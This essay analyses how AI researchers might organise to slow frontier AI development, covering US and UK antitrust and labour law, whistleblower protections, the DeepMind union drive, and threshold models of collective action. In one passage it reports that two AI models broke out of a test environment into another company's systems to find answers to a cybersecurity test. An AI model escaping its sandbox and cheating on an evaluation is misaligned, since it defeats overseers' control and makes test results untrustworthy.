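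But the Detrick committee had almost no influence on policy, despite its close ties to the army. It advised the laboratory on how to do its research, not on whether the country should have biological weapons. At the APA, the Defense Department mostly influenced the association, rather than the reverse. Meselson had access to officials without depending on them. Meselson would still have been a Harvard professor if Kissinger had stopped reading his papers, and no colleagues would have lost their jobs.

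A professional body can't easily copy that independence, because it answers to its members. It can publish the advice it receives, refuse to let an employer choose its advisers, and keep people whose jobs depend on a project from writing the rules for it. The last would be hard for a guild of AI engineers, because the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. They could still give evidence to a rule-making committee without having a vote.

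## What competition law and labour law allow

A guild that wanted to restrain AI would eventually need its members to jointly refuse work, and in the United States that can be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". People who break it can get up to ten years in prison, though prosecutors mostly save criminal charges for price-fixing and similar schemes. Customers and rivals who lose money can sue for three times their loss.

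Professionals sell their services, so the Act covers them too. Suppose a city pays lawyers $30 an hour to defend poor clients, and 100 lawyers take the work. If 90 of them agree to refuse new cases, the city has to raise its rate until enough lawyers come back. An agreement to withhold work therefore has much the same effect as an agreement on price. Any lawyer may refuse alone, because the offence is agreeing to refuse together.

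Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal "per se", which means that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason". Under this rule, judges ask only whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and they don't accept other justifications, however sensible.

### Public safety as a defence

In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) adopted an ethical rule against competitive bidding. Members could not discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, and had to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing prices. The government sued in 1972. NSPE replied that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, and that people might die as a result.

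The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 without deciding whether low bids led to dangerous buildings. The trial court had made no finding on that question, and the justices thought it didn't need to. They called the safety argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An industry that wanted an exception had to ask Congress for one. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) notes that the Court repeated this in 2021, in a case about payments to college athletes.

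The NSPE ruling would hurt a guild that argued that competition between laboratories is itself the danger, as most advocates of a slowdown believe. But it leaves room for ethical rules that promote competition. A guild could probably require members to report test results honestly, since this would help customers compare models. A rule against training models above a certain size would limit what laboratories can sell, and a court would probably treat it like NSPE's bidding ban.

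The courts also barred NSPE from adopting any official opinion that implied competitive bidding was unethical. Chief Justice Burger dissented from that part of the ruling (Vile 2009, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978)*). If a guild enforced an illegal halt, a court might similarly bar it from publishing a policy that called the work wrong.

### The boiler letter

A guild could also get into legal trouble by setting safety standards. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The code required boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a newcomer, Hydrolevel, won an important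 customer with a version that included a time delay.

A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a delay was acceptable. The chairman then wrote ASME's answer, and an ASME employee signed it without checking. The answer said that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. A manufacturer could prevent this by mounting the device higher, but McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

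ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court held it liable, by six votes to three, because the volunteers had appeared to speak for it. A society that could escape liability through ignorance would have a reason not to check what its committees did. ASME later settled for $4.75 million.

An AI guild would also depend on volunteers from competing laboratories. If an employee of one laboratory wrote the guild's opinion that a rival's model was unsafe, the guild could owe the rival triple damages. The guild could reduce this risk by having several people review each opinion and excluding anyone whose employer would benefit, but this would slow its warnings.

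### Lawyers who stopped taking cases

The case closest to a researchers' walkout began in Washington, DC, in 1983. About 100 private lawyers handled most of the court-appointed criminal defence work, at $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. The mayor sympathised but said he had no money for a raise. That September about 90 per cent of the lawyers stopped taking new cases. Within ten days officials believed the criminal courts were about to collapse, and the city raised the rate to $35.

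In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old fees had been too low and that the lawyers' boycott had improved the defence of poor people, but it still unanimously found the boycott illegal. The lawyers could lobby for higher fees, because antitrust law does not forbid asking the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. But they had restricted competition themselves to get the law. The Court also held, by six votes to three, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did not need to prove that the lawyers had market power.

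The lawyers had relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, had boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment, and the Court held that the constitutional right to free speech protected their peaceful boycott. The justices distinguished the lawyers' case because the lawyers wanted more money, while the residents "sought no special advantage for themselves".

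Researchers who stopped work over safety would fall between these cases. Like the residents in *Claiborne*, they would not be asking for money. But they would be withholding a service they sell, whereas the residents were customers fighting for constitutional rights. A halt could also protect the value of the researchers' shares if it kept newcomers from catching up. I do not expect a court to extend *Claiborne* to them, because it would then have to weigh the dangers of AI against the benefits of competition, which courts may not do under the NSPE decision.

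### The laboratories' own problem

Companies are already testing these rules. On 12 September 2026 the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Six days later four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products.

According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint contains no leaked documents. It alleges that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the risk. A conditional pledge reassures people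 only if they can see who has signed, but the list of signatories would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

The companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption but have received little sympathy so far. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration sees the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, judging by the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

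Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. The Justice Department, for example, can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks the laboratories already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. His view is plausible for sharing test methods or incident reports, but much less so for an agreed halt.

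### The exemption that employees already have

Two acts of Congress together exempt employees from the Sherman Act when they strike for better terms, even against several employers at once, as car workers did at Ford, General Motors and Stellantis in 2023. The Clayton Act of 1914 declared that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity", and a 1932 law stopped federal courts from issuing injunctions in most labour disputes. The Washington lawyers could not use this exemption because they were in business for themselves. Most AI researchers are employees, which is a guild's biggest legal advantage.

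Workers lose their antitrust exemption if they combine with businesses to restrict a market. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Court ruled against New York electricians who had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep outside equipment out of the city. A guild that included chief executives, or that arranged a halt with the laboratories' approval, would also risk losing the exemption.

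The action must also grow out of a labour dispute. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. In one case the Supreme Court refused to allow an injunction ordering them back to work, even though their motive was political, partly because they and their employer disagreed about the meaning of a no-strike clause. In another it held that the union had illegally harmed an importer that had no part in the dispute. So researchers would be safest striking against their own employer over something in their contracts.

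### Who counts as an employee

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld the right of seven workers without a union to walk out of a machine shop that was freezing cold. But the Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others for the employer. Supervisors may join a union, but the company can dismiss them for it.

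A senior researcher with "lead" in their job title may still be an employee if they give technical advice, but may not be if they decide who works on what. The US Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy from the right to bargain. In 1980 it held that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they largely controlled its academic affairs. If a guild won its members real authority over which models a laboratory trains, the laboratory could argue that they had become managers and lost that right.

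### Can a union bargain about safety?

An employer must bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". It may refuse to discuss other subjects, and a union may not refuse to sign a contract in order to win concessions on them. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that a company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business, only over the effects on staff. A decision to train a larger model looks similar, since it concerns what the company makes.

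Supporters of an AI union reply that it could reach much of the same ground through ordinary employment terms. It could ask for:

- a rule that the company may dismiss people only for good cause
- a right to refuse certain assignments without punishment
- share awards that keep vesting during a strike
- severance pay and help with visas for people who leave over safety.

Nurses' unions already bargain over staffing levels, which affect both nurses' workload and patients' safety. In 2023 Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI after a 148-day strike.

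I think the supporters are right about these terms, but that the terms would achieve only part of what they want. The nurses and writers bargained over their own workload, pay and credit. A right to refuse an assignment is also a personal working condition, and it would make refusing easier, but it would not stop the company from giving the work to somebody else. A union could win a promise to halt training only if the company chose to discuss it.

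Strikers also risk losing their jobs. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), a telegraph company had replaced striking operators in San Francisco with staff from other offices, and the Supreme Court said it could keep the replacements when the strike ended. Replaced strikers go on a list for future vacancies, but those who struck over an employer's breach of labour law get their jobs back at once. Top AI researchers would be harder to replace than telegraph operators, but they could lose millions of dollars in unvested shares along with their jobs. Those on H-1B work visas generally have at most 60 days to find a new sponsor once their employment ends.

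### British rules

British law lets managers join the same union as their staff and gives them the same rights. If an employer with at least 21 workers refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body. Traditionally, at least 10 per cent of the workers it wanted to represent had to be members, and it then had to win a ballot with both a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40 per cent of everyone eligible to vote. In a group of 1,000 where 500 voted, it needed 400 votes. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for dropping the 40 per cent condition, so that 251 votes would be enough, and lets ministers reduce the membership requirement to as little as 2 per cent.

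These rules would help Google DeepMind's London staff, who have begun a union drive, to win recognition. But an employer forced to recognise a union only has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, a narrower range of subjects than in America. The same Act also removed a 12-week limit on strikers' protection from dismissal during a lawful strike.

A lawful strike in Britain must mainly concern working terms. One case comes close to the AI researchers' position. In 1977 BBC staff threatened to block the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute, though Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing members from such broadcasts. The House of Lords later doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into a trade dispute so easily. Still, a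 right to refuse looks like the best demand in Britain too.

### Speaking out alone

An engineer may want to warn people without organising anything. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

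California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap. A developer of frontier models may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues able to investigate, and large developers must provide an anonymous way to report.

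The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed it. An engineer who noticed a danger while working on something else might not qualify. The law also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press.

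The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of dangers to the public that break no law. The bill had not passed by August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch urged Congress to strengthen it in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). They also describe how hard retaliation is to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies.

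No general American law stops a company from buying a departing researcher's silence about a lawful but dangerous project. California voids clauses that hide unlawful conduct at work, and in 2023 federal labour officials ruled against broad silence clauses in severance agreements for non-supervisors. Neither rule was written with AI risk in mind. British law, by contrast, protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law, and voids contracts that forbid such reports. Workers who go to the press must meet stricter conditions to be protected.

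### A halt at three laboratories

Suppose 100 researchers at each of three American laboratories publicly agree to stop training more capable models. Each will resume when their laboratory passes an outside test of whether it can detect sabotage by its models. Of the 300 researchers, 60 assign work to others and 30 are contractors.

The 60 are probably supervisors, so their employers could dismiss them for taking part. The 30 contractors are in much the same position as the Washington lawyers and might be breaking the Sherman Act. The other 210 can claim the labour exemption, but a court might decide that this is not a labour dispute, because their demand is about how the company builds its product.

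The researchers also plan to continue their other work. That would be a mistake, because American labour law does not protect employees who refuse part of their job while drawing pay for the rest. In 1946 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Montgomery Ward clerks who refused to process orders from a plant on strike but kept doing their other tasks. The researchers would be safer walking out completely.

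Small changes to the plan would alter their position a good deal:

| What the researchers do | Competition law | Their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Each resigns after deciding alone | Lawful | Gone |
| All 300 ask Congress to require the test, and keep working | Lawful | Fairly safe |
| The 210 walk out until the test is passed | Uncertain | Weak protection |
| The 210 strike for a contractual right to refuse training work | Probably exempt | Protected, but replaceable |
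| The three laboratories agree to the halt with them | Probably illegal without an exemption | Safe |

The strike for a right to refuse has the best chance of being both lawful and disruptive. Unions at the three laboratories could time their contracts to expire together, so that all 210 researchers could stop work at once. The demand would have to be sincere, because a court could disregard one that was only a cover for a halt. If the unions won, the laboratories could resume training the next day with whoever was willing. The option in the last row would stop the work more reliably, but the researchers would need Congress to act.

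## What AI engineers have tried and how their position compares

AI engineers have already used most of the methods legally open to them. Since 2018 they have written open letters, started a union drive, petitioned the US government and resigned in public. Their clearest win over an employer on a matter of principle came at Google in 2018, but Google has since reversed it.

### Google and the Pentagon

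The letter against Project Maven, Google's work on a Pentagon AI programme, drew about 4,000 signatures, and around a dozen people resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It could afford to concede because the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google quietly removed the promise from its website in February 2025. Maven grew without Google. AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare* cites a finding by CSET, a Washington research centre, that Maven let 20 people do targeting work that had once needed 2,000.

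Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to drop their limits on military use, and Anthropic refused. Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with "We Will Not Be Divided", a joint letter against using their companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Lee (2026) reported an early count of 176 signatures from Google and 47 from OpenAI. More than 600 Google employees also signed a letter opposing a deal for classified military work.

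In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements. The Pentagon ordered the armed forces and their contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

Nearly 5 per cent of Google's staff supported the 2018 letter. The 600 who signed in 2026 were about 0.3 per cent of a workforce that had more than doubled. Employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position since 2018. But Google also had more to lose by refusing the government, which had just punished Anthropic, so a bigger letter might have failed too.

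### The union drive at DeepMind

In May that year the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98 per cent of its members at Google DeepMind in London had voted to seek recognition. Google pointed out that only union members, not the whole staff, had voted. If 100 of the roughly 1,000 eligible employees had belonged to the union, 98 votes would have produced the same percentage.

The union wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries and to restore its 2018 promise. It also asked for an independent ethics body and for employees to have the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The campaign's plans included "research strikes", in which staff would stop improving products such as Gemini.

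Talks on voluntary recognition went badly. On 12 November the CWU and another union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a WIRED report. A CWU official complained that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of the union. On 2 November, Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) had reported that Google would let a third union, Prospect, recruit on its premises, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

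The ballot had not yet taken place at the start of December. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote that it would cover 1,200 staff. The organisers hoped that more than half would vote. Two of them spoke to her anonymously.

A win would produce the first recognised union at a frontier laboratory. Google would still not have to bargain over military contracts, so the right to refuse is the most promising demand.

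### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement that asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down, followed a security failure. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread alarm inside the laboratories.

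The number of signatures later passed 1,300. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes a tally by Andrew Trask from the day the statement appeared:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff listed on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

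The staff totals presumably include salespeople, lawyers and others who train no models, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. Mowshowitz also thought far more than 4 per cent of the most senior people had signed. Hardly anyone at SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, signed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which required nothing of them. Its signatories disagreed about what should happen next. One OpenAI employee wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

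### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 7 September 2026 he resigned in a long public post, warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" and believed no rival would be as responsible. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions".

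Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his account, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that developers carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

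By then both companies had paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. But on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Five days after Coxon's post, the four largest laboratories endorsed slower development. Coxon probably deserves little of the credit, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly supported a slowdown the day before Coxon resigned. His resignation did more to bring his colleagues' views into the open. Hubinger and Marks were especially believable because they had no reason to exaggerate the dangers of their own employer's work.

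### Should worried staff stop if nobody else does?

People who share Coxon's fears disagree about his choice. In October Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and influential blogger, published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and Alexander defines its supporters as people who think worried employees should quit, even if their company is better than its rivals and even if they work on safety. They also think worried companies and countries should stop regardless of what others do.

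Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen. His fallback, which he calls Plan C, relies on the developers who take the danger most seriously. They would build a lead, agree to pause when AI was about to become extremely dangerous, and use the time to make one system safe. They would release it just before their rivals caught up. If the most worried people and companies stop now, others will be in the lead when the time comes to pause. Alexander favours labour organisation, which fits his argument, since a union can put pressure on a company without removing the people who worry most.

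Whether worried staff should stay at the leading companies or leave depends heavily on how much good they do by staying, which outsiders can hardly measure. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a worldwide pause has a 20 per cent chance of happening and would give humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving. Without a pause, the chance of survival is 60 per cent if worried staff stay and 50 per cent if they leave. Staying then gives an overall chance of 66 per cent, and leaving would have to raise the chance of a pause from 20 to 40 per cent to match it. But if leaving lowers the chance of survival without a pause only from 60 to 58 per cent, raising the chance of a pause to 25 per cent is enough.

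Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks they may do less good than Alexander supposes. He agrees that a pause may fail and that somebody should prepare for that, but he denies that everyone has to, and he expects reasonable forms of stopping to help with that preparation too. He also argues that advancing the technology uses up the time left to make it safe, and that resignations with public warnings obviously work. Coxon's case supports the last point if "work" means drawing attention to the danger, but no resignation has yet stopped a training run.

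Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company stop its training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and move the staff to safety work and products. It would resume if the others did not follow. If a company with a six-month lead paused for two months and nobody joined it, it would still be about four months ahead, so it would risk much less than if it stopped for good. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

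Irving doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if their rivals do. They would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, which companies seldom do. A company can check whether it has stopped its own training much more easily than whether a competitor has.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he argues against Alexander by citing an old essay in which Alexander preferred methods that work better for people who are right, such as honest argument, to methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin puts racing to stay ahead in the second group, because every developer who thinks it is the responsible one can adopt the same plan. He considers the fallback functionally the same as the plan of people who openly want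 their own side to dominate.

Alexander replied that he, too, prefers bargains in which everyone gains. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him repeating that his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree on one. Buterin's objection is strongest against this second choice, because it depends on competitors cooperating when a lead is most valuable.

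The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who later ran the Pugwash conferences, faced a similar choice in late 1944. He left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. The authorities let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why, and the project continued. An AI researcher today can usually leave and explain why, unless a confidentiality agreement prevents it.

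### How one person can hold back a crowd

Many people may share a concern even when only one resigns over it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people who might riot, each of whom would join only once a certain number of others were already rioting. He called that number the person's threshold.

Suppose 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 starts rioting alone. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with a threshold of 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start but nobody would join, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

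As with the riot, two groups of engineers with almost identical opinions could behave completely differently in a walkout. Coxon's colleagues may have stayed because they disagreed with him, or because the few most ready to follow him were waiting for one or two more people to leave first. We can't tell which from the number of people who leave.

A conditional pledge can get past this gap because nobody has to go second. Each engineer privately tells a trusted organiser how many others would have to leave before they would. The organiser then looks for the largest group whose members would all be satisfied if they left together. In the second crowd, that group is all 100 people, because each would see 99 others leaving and nobody's threshold is higher than 99.

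The method cannot create support, though. If 40 of the 100 would never leave and the other 60 each want at least 70 companions, the organiser will find no group. People may also overstate how bold they are when nothing holds them to a promise. To discourage this, the organiser can ask for a deposit that they lose if they fail to leave. A resignation contract is stricter. Each person signs an undated letter of resignation, and the organiser delivers the letters only when there are enough.

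British family doctors did something close to this in 1965. About 18,000 of them, a large majority, gave the British Medical Association undated resignations from the National Health Service. The government negotiated a better contract, and the association never had to deliver the letters. But the doctors wanted money and better working conditions, which the government could give them without closing the service.

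### Tallies and trust

Whoever keeps the list has to check that people work where they claim to, and keep their names confidential. A union, a law firm or a staff group such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff could do this. "We Will Not Be Divided" verified its signatories but let them stay anonymous in public.

A published tally helps because people respond to the support they can see. It is more useful if it shows each company separately, since an engineer at Anthropic may be willing to leave only if people at OpenAI do too. It should also separate researchers from other staff. Even with a thousand signatures from people who don't train models, a researcher would not know whether a training run was likely to stop.

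But a tally can also discourage people. If a resignation pledge stalled at 4 per cent, those who had expected more might conclude that it was hopeless. The organisers could avoid this by publishing the total only when it passed certain levels, though people might then take the lack of an update as a bad sign.

AI staff have shown that they can organise a threat of mass resignation within days. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees soon signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought him back and resigned. He returned within five days.

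The staff's threat to leave was conditional, and the rising number who joined it was widely reported, as the theory recommends. The staff also had several advantages that a safety walkout would lack. Microsoft had promised all of them jobs, so they risked little by leaving. If the company fell apart, they could lose a planned sale of employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. And they wanted to continue their work under the same boss, so hardly anyone had a reason to free ride. Engineers who wanted to halt that work could not expect a competitor to offer them jobs that didn't involve building the same thing.

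### What an employer can do about it

Granovetter's model also suggests that an employer might prevent a walkout by persuading only the few people who would join early, rather than the whole staff. A retention bonus, a promotion or a place on a safety committee might be enough to raise someone's threshold from 1 to 2.

An employer can also dismiss those people. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 workers, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Labour law limits such dismissals, but a legal challenge can take years, and colleagues hear about the firings long before a court rules on them.

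A company can also grant part of a demand. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July statement and paused some of their training, which may have persuaded moderate employees that protest was unnecessary. A real concession gives staff what they wanted, but they can't easily tell it from a temporary one. Google's promise on weapons, for example, lasted less than seven years.

Management finds a conditional pledge harder to counter, because it can't tell who would leave until all the signers leave together. It could still ask people whether they had signed, or offer large payments to anyone who promised to stay for a year. Organisers might respond by setting the target well above the number they need, so that the walkout would still work if some signers changed their minds.

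### How long will they be hard to replace?

All these methods depend on the company needing its staff. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote most of the new code in its codebase. The July statement warned that the leading companies thought they might soon automate AI research as well.

Writing code is only part of an AI engineer's job, since somebody still has to choose experiments and judge results. But OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so its staff may not stay hard to replace for long.

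Even partial automation could make a walkout much harder. In the earlier example of 100 engineers, the project halted if 60 refused, so the company needed 41 to stay. If AI agents took over half the work of those 41, the company would need only 21, and 80 engineers would have to refuse to halt the project. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) describes AI as a major reason tech workers in general have lost power over their employers.

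AI agents may give a few researchers more bargaining power for a while. If ten researchers direct agents that do the work of 200, losing five of those researchers could disrupt far more work than before. A walkout by such a small group would also be easier to organise. But these researchers are likely to be the best paid and the closest to management, and their advantage would last only until agents can direct other agents.

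Engineers who want to use their power therefore have a reason to act soon, but many of their colleagues will want to wait for clearer evidence of danger. A conditional pledge could help with this too, if a specified event triggered it, such as a laboratory letting AI run its research without human approval. Staff could sign while they were still scarce, but they would have to act on the pledge later, when walking out might no longer hurt the company.

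### The earlier groups compared

Scarcity is only one part of a bargaining position. The table sets AI engineers beside three of their predecessors:

| | Atomic scientists, 1945 | Molecular biologists, 1974 | Missile defence boycotters, 1985 | AI engineers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity of skill | High, but the bomb was nearly finished | High | Low: ten proposals for every grant | High at the top, and threatened by AI agents |
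| Employers | One government project | Many universities | Many universities | A handful of frontier laboratories |
| Cost of refusing | Career and security clearance | Delay to some experiments | One source of grants | Salary, unvested shares, sometimes a visa |
| Who could enforce a halt | The government | NIH, through its grants | Congress | The government |
| Government demand | Very high | Low | High | High |
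| Main rivals | Germany, then the Soviet Union | Foreign laboratories, which joined the pause | The Soviet Union | Other companies and China |

Having few employers helps AI engineers find one another, and the July statement reached most of the important laboratories within days. But it also leaves anyone who quits with few places to go. A biologist who gave up one experiment in 1974 could soon start another, while an engineer who refuses to work on frontier models has to leave frontier research altogether, because only those few employers can pay for the computers.

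No earlier group had so much money at stake. In September, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. At $2 trillion, an engineer with a thousandth of 1 per cent of the company would own $20 million of it. An engineer who left with half of that unvested would lose $10 million. A successful halt might also lower the value of the half the engineer kept.

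Wealth from shares can also make engineers more independent. Once a company's shares trade publicly and any waiting period has passed, a long-serving employee can sell enough to live on for life. Few physicists or biologists could afford to retire at 35 over a matter of principle. Recent hires would have much less freedom, so a pledge that relied on wealthy veterans might leave out the engineers who do most of the daily work.

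Visas add to the inequality. In a study of papers from a leading 2022 conference, the research group MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had done their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Not all of them need a visa, but those who do may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

AI engineers have no equivalent of the NIH or of Breit's journal editors. The American government is the closest. In the summer of 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and made OpenAI delay the full release of another. The orders applied to release, not training, but they show that the state can quickly hold back a frontier model.

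That same government wants the technology. During the dispute over military use, it threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the state. In 1974, no agency was pressing Berg's group to finish its experiments. If AI staff persuade their company to refuse, the government may punish the company and a rival may get the contract, as happened after the letters of early 2026.

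Foreign competition also works differently now. The atomic scientists could not reach their Soviet counterparts, whereas American and Chinese AI researchers meet and read one another's papers. But a pledge that requires signatures from every serious developer would need Chinese engineers to sign, and they could hardly walk out of a project their government wanted. A pledge limited to American and British laboratories would slow the leaders and give others time to catch up. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far behind the others are and whether their governments would halt work in response.

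### What researchers think

A guild would also need members who agree on what to restrain. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent. Nolan notes that the figure was 10 per cent when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. AI Impacts also asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current rate and 38 per cent a faster rate.

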